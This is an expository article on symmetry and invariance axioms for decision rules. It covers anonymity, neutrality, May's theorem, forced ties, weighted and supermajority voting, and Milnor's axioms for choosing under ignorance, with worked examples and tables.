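# Symmetry and Invariance Axioms for Choosing Decision Rules

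## What it means to require symmetry of a decision rule

A symmetry or invariance axiom limits how the output of a decision rule may vary when its input changes in a specified way. Often it requires that the output not vary at all. If two voters trade ballots, the election should have the same winner. If a doctor describes a treatment by its death rate instead of its survival rate, the patient should make the same choice. Researchers use such axioms in decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, usually under uncertainty, and in social choice theory, which studies how a group should turn its members' preferences into a joint decision. In both fields, they specify which changes should make no difference and then work out which rules meet that requirement.

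The word "axiom" has a weaker meaning here than in mathematics. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) explain in *What's in an axiom?* that logicians use it for a property that is obviously true, while social choice theorists use it for one that is obviously desirable. Proponents of an axiom in social choice therefore have to argue for it, and others may reject it.

### Problems, rules and transformations

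A decision problem consists of the options and the information that bears on them. For one person, this information is the possible states of the world and the outcome of each option in each state. For a group, it is the members' preferences. A decision rule is a function that takes any problem of a given class and returns the acceptable options or a ranking of the options. An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, is a decision rule whose input is the preferences or utilities of several people. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone.

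In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) split every decision into an input, a rule and an outcome. They put no limits on the inputs, so the same terms apply to one person's choice and to an election. The split matters because most symmetry conditions concern the rule, not the outcome. Someone who sees one set of ballots and one winner can judge whether the winner was a sensible choice, but not whether the rule counted the ballots equally. To judge equality, they would need to know who would have won if different people had cast the same ballots.

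A transformation turns one problem into another, for example by exchanging two voters' ballots. A decision rule *f* is invariant under a transformation *g* if *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every problem *x*, meaning that transforming the problem leaves the output unchanged. The rule is equivariant if *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)) for every *x*, meaning that transforming the problem transforms the output in the same way.

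Suppose Ann and Ben must decide whether an empty plot becomes a park or a library. Ann votes for the park and Ben for the library. Under the rule "Ann decides", the park wins. If they swap ballots, Ann's vote is for the library, so the library wins, even though the two ballots are the same as before. The rule is not invariant under swapping voters. If we instead swap the names of the options on the original ballots, Ann's vote becomes a vote for the library and Ben's a vote for the park. The library wins again, but this time the outcome should change, because the swap also turns the original winner, "park", into "library". The rule is equivariant under renaming the options.

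The rule "park, unless both vote for the library" treats the two voters alike but favors the park. Suppose the voters disagree, so the park wins. If they swap ballots, the park still wins. If the names of the options are swapped on the ballots instead, the library should win, but the park wins again. A rule that chooses whatever the two agree on, and declares a tie when they disagree, passes both tests. In social choice theory, a rule satisfies anonymity if swapping which person holds which preference leaves the result unchanged, and neutrality if renaming the options renames the result in the same way.

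If Ann votes for the park and Ben for the library, swapping the voters and swapping the options produce the same new ballots, with Ann for the library and Ben for the park. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same, while neutrality requires the park and the library to trade places in it. Only a tie meets both requirements, so every rule that is both anonymous and neutral must declare a tie, though neither condition alone would require one.

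Equivariance is a reasonable demand only where the problem has the symmetry. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Invariance of a statistical procedure* sets out the conditions for this in statistics. For example, if a temperature is estimated from noisy readings and five degrees are added to every reading, the estimate should also rise by five degrees, provided that the readings shift along with the true temperature, that the penalty for a mistake depends only on the size of the error, and that no prior information favours some temperatures over others. The last condition fails if the readings come from a living patient, because body temperatures cluster around 37 degrees, so a good estimate will not simply rise by as much as the readings do.

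### Pareto and dominance

Invariance and equivariance restrict how a rule's answers to different problems relate to each other, but they don't ensure that the answers are good. For example, a rule that always declares a tie is anonymous and neutral, and so is a rule that always elects the less popular of two options. Theorists exclude such rules by adding conditions that connect the output to what people want.

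For groups, the usual requirement is the Pareto condition, under which an aggregation rule must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. A rule that only picks winners satisfies the condition if it never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one. For a single person facing uncertainty, the counterpart is dominance, which replaces people with states of the world. An option that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state, must be preferred. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call dominance "perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice". Symmetry conditions conflict with the Pareto condition and dominance more than with any others, because these two can require a strict preference between options that a symmetry condition ranks equally.

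### What the theorems prove

Endriss and Schmidtlein count every possible rule for two voters and two options. Ann and Ben can cast four pairs of ballots, and for each pair a rule can return the park, the library or a tie, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. The table adds the condition of resoluteness, which requires a rule to always return exactly one option, without ties or lotteries.

| Conditions | Rules that satisfy them |
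|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Anonymity | 27 |
| Resoluteness | 16 |
| Neutrality | 9 |
| Anonymity and resoluteness | 8 |
| Neutrality and resoluteness | 4 |
| Anonymity and neutrality | 3 |
| Anonymity, neutrality and resoluteness | 0 |

The three rules that are anonymous and neutral all give a tie when Ann and Ben disagree. When they agree, one rule picks the option they both prefer, one picks the other option, and one still gives a tie. Only the first, which is majority rule, also satisfies the Pareto condition. This result is a small example of a characterization theorem, a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a list of axioms. Such a proof must show that the rule satisfies the axioms and that every other rule violates at least one of them. The second part is nearly always harder. May's theorem of 1952 characterizes majority rule between two options for any number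 of voters, with a different axiom in place of the Pareto condition.

Anyone who accepts all the axioms in a characterization is committed to the rule, so a critic of the rule has to say which axiom is wrong. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, describe this as rhetoric in the respectable sense of the word. Advice to maximize a numerical utility function can sound bizarre when feelings are at stake, but most listeners will grant that they should be able to compare any two options, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A theorem showing that these two conditions are equivalent to utility maximization may then persuade them.

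If resoluteness replaces the Pareto condition, no rule satisfies all the axioms. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses this case to introduce impossibility theorems, which prove that no rule satisfies every axiom on a list. The most famous is Arrow's, on ranking three or more options. The logic is the same as in a characterization, but the practical implication is different. A characterization can serve as a recommendation for a rule, whereas an impossibility theorem shows that at least one axiom must be dropped but not which one. For example, a committee that cannot accept ties may give its chair a casting vote, which violates anonymity, or keep the status quo, which violates neutrality. Thomson (2023) argues in *Characterizations and Impossibilities* that the real purpose of axiomatic work is to learn about such trade-offs, not to derive a neat characterization of a particular rule.

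### Why a change should make no difference

People defend invariance conditions on three grounds, and they are not equally firm.

The strongest reason to require a rule to treat two inputs alike is that they describe the same problem. Tversky and Kahneman use the word "invariance" only for this case, and note that theorists mostly assume it without listing it as an axiom. In an experiment they report, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, and that all 100 survive radiation therapy. Others read that 10 die during or after surgery and none during radiation. Both groups also saw figures for one and five years, again given as survivors or as deaths. Of those given survival figures, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% of those given mortality figures. The effect was no smaller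 among experienced physicians than among a group of clinic patients.

Failures of this kind can lead people into dominated choices. In another of their experiments, 150 people made two choices at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular answers give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular answers give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. Strictly, this is stochastic dominance, which compares the odds of each result rather than the results in each state. The worse pair was chosen by 73% of respondents and the better pair by 3%. When the experimenters presented the combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one.

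Few people, if any, think a good rule should behave like this. People can dispute, however, whether two descriptions are of the same problem. Tversky and Kahneman leave that to the decision maker's judgment on reflection. The judgment is easy in the cancer example, but much harder when someone proposes to split one state of the world into two, or to count two similar options as one.

Anonymity needs a different defence. When Ann and Ben swap ballots, the facts change, because a different person now wants the park. That this difference should not count is a moral or political claim, which careful description cannot establish. The claim is persuasive for citizens in an election but not for shareholders with unequal stakes, and most people would not want anonymity on a panel where one member is an expert and the others are guessing. Neutrality also needs a moral or political defence, since a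 legislature may have reasons to favour existing law over a proposed change. Endriss and Schmidtlein say that nobody need accept the axioms in their catalogue in all circumstances.

The remaining justification is that a rule should give consistent answers to related problems. Independence under risk, for example, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion should not change which of the two is preferred. Someone who prefers prize A to prize B should therefore also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "B if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing". Conditions on time are similar. One is that delaying two future rewards equally should not reverse the preference between them.

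These are invariance conditions only in a wider sense. They require the comparison between two options to stay the same when both are altered in the same way. A bet on rain is not another description of the prize, and no one is treated unfairly if the preference changes, so the argument for these conditions is about coherence. The main argument for independence is that only one state will occur, so it is reasonable to compare the options state by state and ignore the states in which they give the same result. This is a substantive claim about how to value gambles, and many theorists reject it. Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions behind expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, by how compelling they are. They put invariance in their narrow sense at the top, as something every theorist accepts, and independence,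 which they call cancellation, at the bottom.

### Harmless axioms and strong combinations

A standing objection to choosing rules by axioms is that an axiom can seem harmless by itself but be very restrictive when combined with others. People who accept a list of axioms one at a time may therefore not know what they have agreed to.

A theorem of Amartya Sen's is a good illustration, although it has no symmetry condition. His axiom of liberalism gives each person control of at least one pair of options, meaning that whichever of the two they like less is not chosen. The pair might differ only in the colour of that person's bedroom walls, so this seems a very modest freedom. Suppose there are three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. Ann controls the pair *a* and *b*, and Ben controls the pair *b* and *c*. Ann ranks the options *c*, *a*, *b* from best to worst, and Ben ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Ann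 prefers *a* to *b*, which rules out *b*. Ben prefers *b* to *c*, which rules out *c*. Both prefer *c* to *a*, so the Pareto condition rules out *a*, and no option is left. No rule for two or more people and more than two options satisfies both liberalism and the Pareto condition.

Endriss and Schmidtlein measure an axiom's strength as the share of all conceivable rules that it excludes, and by that measure even axioms that seem mild are strong. With four options, neutrality excludes more rules than the Condorcet condition, which requires an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote to be the sole winner. This is so even though nearly every familiar voting rule is neutral and the Condorcet condition looks far more demanding. With three options and an odd number of voters, the Condorcet condition excludes more. These counts deserve limited weight because they include every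 absurd function from ballots to winners, and nothing is lost by excluding those. But they do suggest that how mild an axiom seems is poor evidence of how much it rules out.

A valid proof of a surprising theorem establishes only that one cannot hold the premises and deny the conclusion. Someone who was sure of the axioms should accept the conclusion, but someone who finds the conclusion incredible now has a reason to doubt an axiom. Endriss and Schmidtlein quote the economist Charles Plott, who wrote that "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly" when axioms prove inconsistent. They contrast him with Philippe Mongin, who warned against reading too much into technical results. Readers of Arrow's theorem divided in a similar way. Some concluded that government by the will of the people is an illusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts,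 while others concluded that some of Arrow's conditions were unreasonable.

Gilboa and colleagues observe that a rule may seem unreasonable when stated directly but compelling when stated as axioms, even though a characterization shows that the two are equivalent. They compare this to a framing effect, like the one respondents showed in the experiment on lung cancer treatments. This is a reason to test a proposed rule on particular cases as well as read its axioms, and not to assume that the axioms are the more trustworthy of the two.

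## Equal treatment of voters and of options

Anonymity and neutrality are conditions on how a decision rule *f* responds to permutations of the voters and of the options. Let a profile *P* be the list of all the voters' preferences. A permutation π of the voters reassigns the ballots among them. The rule is anonymous if *f*(π(*P*)) = *f*(*P*) for every profile and every π, so anonymity is an invariance condition. A permutation σ of the options renames them in the same way on every ballot. The rule is neutral if *f*(σ(*P*)) = σ(*f*(*P*)) for every profile and every σ, so neutrality is an equivariance condition.

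A secret ballot guarantees anonymity, because whoever counts the votes cannot tell who cast them. Theorists also impose anonymity when the "voters" are successive generations or the annotators whose judgments train an AI system.

### May's theorem

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only decision rule for two options that satisfies these two conditions and one more. We can write 1 for a vote for *x*, −1 for a vote for *y* and 0 for indifference, and use the same numbers for the result, with 0 meaning a tie. Neutrality then requires that reversing the sign of every vote reverses the sign of the result.

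The added condition, positive responsiveness, requires that if *x* wins or ties and one voter then moves towards *x*, *x* must win outright. The voter may move from *y* to indifference, from *y* to *x*, or from indifference to *x*. May's theorem is that majority rule is the only rule that gives a definite result for every profile, counting a tie as a result, and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive.

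The proof in Hansen (2009), *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, starts from anonymity, which implies that only the vote counts matter. If two profiles have the same number of votes for *x*, for *y* and for neither, some permutation of the voters turns one into the other, so the result must be the same.

Next, suppose *x* and *y* have equally many votes. Reversing every vote leaves the counts unchanged, so the result is unchanged too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse. Only a tie is its own reverse, so the result is a tie.

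Suppose *x* leads by one vote. If one of its supporters became indifferent, the two options would have equal votes and the result would be a tie. Restoring that vote is a change in favour of *x*, so *x* wins by positive responsiveness. If *x* leads by two, making one supporter indifferent reduces the lead to one, where *x* wins, and restoring the vote keeps *x* the winner. Repeating this step shows that *x* wins with any larger lead, and by neutrality, *y* wins whenever it leads.

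This argument uses indifferent voters, but the theorem also holds when everyone has a strict preference, as Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019) note in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*. Suppose five such voters split 3–2 for *x* and the rule does not make *x* the outright winner. By neutrality, *y* is not the outright winner when it leads 3–2, so *x* wins or ties with only two votes. If one voter then switches from *y* to *x*, positive responsiveness makes *x* the outright winner at 3–2, which contradicts the assumption.

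None of the conditions is redundant, because for each one Hansen gives a rule that violates it and satisfies the others. Counting one person's vote twice violates only anonymity. Requiring *x* to get more than twice as many votes as *y* to win violates only neutrality. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees violates only positive responsiveness.

Positive responsiveness is the most demanding of the three conditions, and it isn't a symmetry condition. It requires that one vote among millions be enough to break a tie. A rule that declares a tie unless one side leads by at least 1% of the votes fails this requirement, so it is not majority rule. Yet it treats voters and options equally, and no vote ever counts against the option it supports. Anyone who thinks the likely counting error is larger than one vote has a reason to prefer the 1% rule. Equal treatment alone therefore does not lead to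 majority rule.

The theorem also does not determine which rule to use with three or more options. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that many methods then satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, and methods that give options points for each rank and add them up. Horan and colleagues obtain a unique rule by also requiring that removing losing options leave the winners unchanged. Their result covers only profiles in which one option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and they show that on most larger classes of profiles no rule meets all the conditions.

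### Why one winner is not always possible

May's theorem allows ties, but a committee with one job to fill has to appoint somebody. If Ann votes for the park and Ben for the library, a rule that is both anonymous and neutral must declare a tie. So with two voters and two options, no resolute rule (one that always picks a single winner) meets both conditions.

Three voters and three options can produce a similar deadlock. One voter ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, another *b*, *c*, *a*, and the third *c*, *a*, *b*. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Renaming *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Neutrality then requires a different winner, but anonymity requires the same one because only the voters have changed places. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys 2026) uses this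 example and proves a general version that also covers chess tournaments and sports leagues. If some symmetry of the results exchanges two competitors, no rule can rank one above the other without using information outside the results, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order.

Whether such deadlocks can arise depends on the numbers of voters and options. The economist Hervé Moulin found the exact conditions, which Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, restate for voters who rank all the options without ties:

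- An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if *m* is not a sum of divisors of *n* that are greater than 1. The same divisor may appear more than once in the sum.
- Such a rule that also satisfies the Pareto condition exists if and only if no prime factor of *n* is less than or equal to *m*.

| Voters (*n*) | Options (*m*) | Does a rule exist? | Does one exist with the Pareto condition? |
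|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | Yes, since 3 is not a sum of 2s | No, since 2 is a prime factor of 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes (majority rule) |
| 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No, since 4 = 2 + 2 | No |

The case of two voters and three options shows why the Pareto condition matters. Suppose Ann ranks the park first and the library second, Ben ranks the library first and the park second, and both rank a school last. The park and the library are interchangeable, so neither can be the sole winner. A resolute rule that is anonymous and neutral must therefore choose the school, even though both voters prefer the park and the library to it. Ozkes and Sanver cite a more general result by Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly that when there are more options than the smallest prime factor of *n*, such a rule must for some profiles choose an option in the bottom half of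 everyone's ranking.

The version with the Pareto condition has a fairly simple proof. If *n* has a divisor *d* with 1 < *d* ≤ *m*, the voters can be split into *d* equal groups that rank the same *d* options at the top in rotating order, as in the Condorcet cycle, with all other options below. The Pareto condition excludes the lower options, and the rotation forces the top *d* to tie.

For the other direction, Ozkes and Sanver use a rule that deletes every option from the ballots except those with the most first places, and repeats this until no more options drop out. The *k* remaining options have equally many first places, and these add up to *n*, so *k* divides *n*. If *n* has no divisor between 2 and *m*, *k* must be 1, so there is a single winner.

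With the Pareto condition, then, an even number of voters never works. With three options, the only numbers of voters that work are those divisible by neither 2 nor 3, which make up a third of all whole numbers. A committee of seven can handle up to six options, but a committee of nine can handle only two.

These results concern only whether a forced tie is possible, and ties can be rare. If 10,000 voters each tossed a coin between two options, they would tie in about 0.8% of elections. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, therefore require only "generic" decisiveness, which allows ties in exceptional cases.

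### Ways of settling ties

A group that needs a single winner has to give up neutrality or anonymity. It can break ties with a fixed ranking of the options, which violates neutrality, or let a designated voter break them, which violates anonymity. Either method may favour an option or a voter more often than necessary. Suppose Ann ranks the park first, the school second and the library last, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, all three options tie. Breaking the tie alphabetically would elect the library, although the school could win without favouritism. Both voters rank the school second, while the park and the library each have one first place and one last place.

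Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, proposes violating anonymity or neutrality only at profiles where every way of breaking the tie would violate one of them. Xia proves that for a wide range of ballot types, any anonymous and neutral rule has a tie-breaking method that achieves this, and gives an efficient algorithm for the case where voters rank all the options. This is fairer than breaking ties by a fixed ranking, though harder to explain to the losers.

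A lottery among the tied options preserves both symmetries, as long as they apply to each option's chance of winning, but the same ballots can produce different winners. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, considers using a lottery for the whole decision. Everyone votes, an official draws one ballot at random, and that ballot decides the outcome. All voters have the same chance of being decisive, but an option with 40% of the votes has only a 40% chance of winning.

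Saunders uses lottery voting to show that democracy and political equality do not entail majority rule. He doesn't claim that it is the best procedure in general, but thinks it has most to offer where there is a permanent minority. If the same 20% of voters lose every majority vote, lottery voting would give them about a fifth of the decisions. The drawback is that an option with 1% support will occasionally beat one with 99%. May's theorem does not exclude lottery voting, because it covers only rules that give a definite result for each profile.

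Others weaken the symmetry conditions themselves. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, divide the voters into subcommittees and the options into subclasses, and require equal treatment only within each. For example, a committee with a president has one subcommittee for the president and another for everyone else. Ozkes and Sanver propose "consequential neutrality", under which each option must win at the same number of possible profiles. This rules out an overall advantage for any option, but an option can still lose a particular vote because of its name.

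### Equal roles instead of anonymity

Some familiar institutions violate anonymity even though no voter has a special position. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) describes nine voters in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Suppose voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B. Policy A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, B carries the last two counties and wins, though A still leads five to four in total votes.

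Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if, for any two voters *v* and *w*, some permutation of the voters puts *v* in *w*'s place without changing the result, however people vote. In the example, voters 1 and 4 can swap places if their whole counties do. A rule that lets a committee's chair decide alone isn't equitable, because no such permutation puts an ordinary member in the chair's place. Under an equitable rule, all voters have the same chance of casting the deciding vote if everyone votes independently and at random.

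This weaker condition permits rules that are very far from majority rule. A winning coalition is a set of voters who always get their way when they agree. In the county example, four voters can form one, and with many large counties, just over a quarter of the electorate can. The share falls further with more layers. If groups of three are nested nine levels deep, 512 out of 19,683 voters can decide the outcome.

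Overlapping committees allow even smaller winning coalitions. Suppose 10,000 voters are arranged in a 100-by-100 grid, and each belongs to one row committee and one column committee. If everyone in some row and some column agrees, their choice wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. Another row and column cannot agree on the opposite option, because every row meets every column. A winning coalition can therefore have only 199 voters, about 2% of the electorate. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that for any number of voters *n*, some equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule has winning coalitions of size 2⌈√*n*⌉ − 1, where ⌈√*n*⌉ is √*n* rounded up. No equitable rule has a winning coalition smaller than √*n*.

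The lower limit is easiest to explain when the voters stand in a circle and rotating them never changes the result. Rotating a winning coalition by any number of places gives another winning coalition. The two must share a member, because otherwise they could vote for different options and both options would have to win. So for every distance from 0 to *n* − 1 places, the original coalition contains an ordered pair of members that far apart, where a member paired with itself has distance 0. A coalition of size *s* has only *s*² ordered pairs, so *s*² must be at least *n*.

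Most people would not regard a rule as fair if 199 voters could overrule 9,801, even if every voter had an equal chance of being among the 199. The 199 also have to be the right people, so whoever assigns the places has a great deal of power, like someone who draws electoral districts. Bartholdi and colleagues treat vulnerability to manipulation as separate from equity. If it is, people want more from equal votes than equal roles.

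A modestly stronger requirement, still much weaker than full anonymity, restores May's conclusion. Any two voters must be able to take the places of any other two, in either order, without affecting results. The county rule fails this test because two voters from one county cannot take the places of two from different counties. For almost all sizes of electorate, majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule that passes. If the requirement covers groups of six instead of pairs, this holds for every size.

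Rules that give voters equal roles can also avoid ties only in some cases. John Isbell showed in 1960 that, when all voters have strict preferences, an equitable and neutral rule can always choose between two options for some even numbers of voters, but that no such rule exists for other even numbers.

### Unequal stakes

The main case against anonymity is that a decision may matter far more to some voters than to others. Suppose Ann and Ben would each gain one unit of welfare from a new road, and their neighbour Carla would lose five. Under majority rule, Ann and Ben outvote her and the road is built. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning the effects on their interests, not how strongly they feel. They see this principle in existing practices, such as letting towns decide local matters and individuals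 decide where to live. On their view, proportionality calls for equal votes in the special case where stakes are roughly equal.

They support the proposal with a theorem. For each pair of options, a voter's weight is how much the choice affects their interests, measured on a scale that can give priority to the worse off. If everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted majority always prefers the option with the higher total on that scale, because the weighted votes for one option minus those for the other equal the difference between the two totals. Weighted majorities therefore cannot cycle. In the road example, the vote is five to two against building.

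The weights must be recalculated for every pair of options, which would be difficult for an election office. Rough estimates may be possible, since people who live beside a proposed road clearly have much at stake whether or not they want it. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, study how bad a winner can be for total welfare when ballots don't record how much voters care. There is no limit without further information, but weighting votes by stakes makes it possible to prove a limit.

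Defenders of equal votes can point out that Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves accept that citizens' stakes in a general election are comparable. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that giving equal consideration to everyone's interests requires equal power over collective matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that equal power does not give interests equal consideration when people with small stakes can outvote those with large ones. Their answer seems right about the road, but less so where people disagree about how large the stakes are. Whoever sets the weights may also choose them to suit a favoured group. John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, a scheme that Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject. Equal votes leave no such discretion, but they still depend on an honest list of voters, and an agent that can copy itself could gain extra votes.

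In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a compromise that gives everyone the same total voting power, to divide as they wish among the decisions that affect them. Carla could then use much of hers on the road and less on other decisions. This violates anonymity in each vote but treats people equally over the whole series.

Unequal votes can also serve equality. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) ask how much weight delegates from groups of different sizes should have if every citizen is to have equal influence. If citizens' preferences are independent and follow the same distribution, weights should be proportional to the square root of group size, so a country with 100 times the population gets 10 times the weight. If opinion divides along national lines, weights should be proportional to population. In both cases, anonymity among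 the delegates would give citizens of large countries less influence than other citizens.

The conflict also depends on what counts as input to the rule. A rule that weights votes by stakes is not anonymous if its input is the ballots alone, but it is anonymous if the input also includes each person's stake, because swapping both ballot and stake between two people doesn't change the result. A defender of anonymity can therefore accept weighted votes in principle and object only to letting officials record stakes.

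### Supermajorities and the status quo

Supermajority rules violate neutrality by design. Let *a* be a constitutional amendment and *b* the existing constitution. Under a quota rule, *a* wins if at least *k* people vote for it, and otherwise *b* wins. As *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (2020) explains, such quotas are the basis of every anonymous rule that always picks one of two options and gives no voter a reason to misreport. If nobody is indifferent, all such rules are quota rules. With *n* voters, swapping the two options turns a quota of *k* into one of *n* + 1 − *k*, so only *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 is neutral. For 101 voters, the neutral quota is 51, while a two-thirds requirement sets the quota at 68. With an even number of voters, no quota is neutral.

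The case for requiring a higher quota to change a constitution is that such changes can be hard to undo and that people make long-term plans based on existing rules. Likewise, requiring a jury to be unanimous to convict favours acquittal because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Both arguments depend on features of the options, not on their names. If the input records which options are hard to undo, a rule can require more votes for those options and still be neutral, because renaming an option does not change what is recorded about it.

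Supporters of simple majorities reply that a supermajority rule protects the status quo, which may itself harm a minority. In the US Senate, opponents of civil rights bills blocked them by using the rule that ending debate requires a supermajority. A two-thirds rule also does not let a minority of less than a third block a change on its own, and it makes change harder for any minority to obtain.

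The outcome can also depend heavily on which option counts as the status quo, and a legislature can often choose this when it drafts a law. If a law remains in force until two-thirds vote to repeal it, its supporters can keep it with just over a third of the votes. If it instead expires unless two-thirds vote to renew it, its opponents can end it with just over a third.

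## Treating unknown states alike

Anonymity requires a voting rule to ignore which voter cast which ballot. A decision maker who has no idea which state of the world is actual can similarly require a decision rule to consider only an option's outcomes, not which state each occurs in. Theories of decision-making under ignorance start from this requirement.

A problem of this kind can be written as a table. Each row is an option, called an act, each column is a state, and each entry is the utility of that act's outcome in that state. The decision maker knows every entry but has no probabilities for the states.

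### Four rules that disagree

Theorists have proposed four main rules for such tables:

- Laplace's rule ranks acts by their average payoff across the states. It relies on the principle of indifference, which tells someone with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another to give them equal probabilities.
- Maximin ranks acts by their worst payoff. Statisticians apply the same idea to the errors of estimates, under the name of minimax estimation.
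- Hurwicz's rule ranks acts by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs, with weights that the decision maker fixes in advance.
- Minimax regret starts from the gap, in each state, between an act's payoff and the best payoff that any available act would give. It picks the act whose largest gap is smallest.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) applies them to an investor choosing among stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs.

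| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Worst | 60% best, 40% worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 | 28.3 | 23 | 31.4 | 71 |
| B | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 2 | 42.8 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 33.7 | 1 | 58.0 | 45 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41.0 | 22 | 54.4 | 27 |

Laplace's rule picks D, maximin picks A, Hurwicz's rule picks C and minimax regret picks B. Hurwicz's rule picks D instead if the best and worst outcomes get equal weight, as in Denœux's own calculation. No stock does at least as well as another in all three scenarios, so dominance rules out none of them.

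### Milnor's axioms

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by their axioms, and later writers mostly cite the version he published in 1954. His main conditions are these:

- Ordering: the rule can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- Symmetry: relabelling the rows or the columns makes no difference.
- Strict domination: an act that pays more than another in every state ranks above it.
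- Row adjunction: adding an act to the table does not change how the existing acts rank against each other.
- Column linearity: adding the same number to every payoff in one column does not change the ranking.
- Column duplication: adding a copy of an existing column does not change the ranking.
- Convexity: if two acts are equally good, tossing a fair coin to decide between them is at least as good as either.
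- Linearity: multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the ranking.
- Continuity: if one act ranks at least as high as another while the payoffs move gradually towards some limit, it still does so at the limit.

The table follows the restatements of Milnor's theorems in Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) and Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006). The axioms marked "needed" together single out the rule. The rule also satisfies the axioms marked "met", but the characterization does not use them.

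| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Symmetry | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Strict domination | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Row adjunction | Needed | Needed | Needed | Violated |
| Row adjunction, only for new acts that are not the sole best in any state | Met | Met | Met | Needed |
| Column linearity | Needed | Violated | Violated | Needed |
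| Column duplication | Violated | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Convexity | Met | Needed | Violated, unless all the weight is on the worst payoff | Needed |
| Linearity | Met | Met | Needed | Met |
| Continuity | Met | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The proof of Laplace's rule starts with two acts that have the same average payoff. Suppose one has payoffs of 1 and 7 in two states, and the other has 6 and 2. Symmetry, row adjunction and ordering make an act exactly as good as one with the same payoffs in a different order, so we can replace (6, 2) with (2, 6). Column linearity then lets us subtract 1 from the first column and 6 from the second, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These are equally good by symmetry, so the original acts are too. The same steps work for any two acts with equal averages. If the averages differ, we can add the difference to every payoff of the act with the lower average.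 The resulting act is exactly as good as the one with the higher average and strictly dominates the one with the lower average, so the act with the higher average is better.

Maximin violates column linearity. Suppose one act pays 0 in the first state and 3 in the second, while another pays 1 in both. Maximin ranks the second act higher. If everyone receives a bonus of 10 in the first state, the acts pay (10, 3) and (11, 1), and maximin reverses its ranking. The bonus is the same whichever act is chosen, but it changes which state is dangerous, and a cautious person has reason to care about that. Puppe and Schlag see little intuitive appeal in the axiom.

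Minimax regret violates row adjunction because an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Denœux adds a stock that pays 100 in scenario 2 and nothing otherwise. B's largest regret rises from 26 to 30, while D's stays at 27, so the rule switches from B to D. Removing the new stock would switch it back, which violates contraction consistency. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls minimax regret a non-starter for this reason, though he notes that the economist Charles Manski defends it. Someone who minds missing opportunities can reply that the new stock should affect the choice because it is another opportunity to miss.

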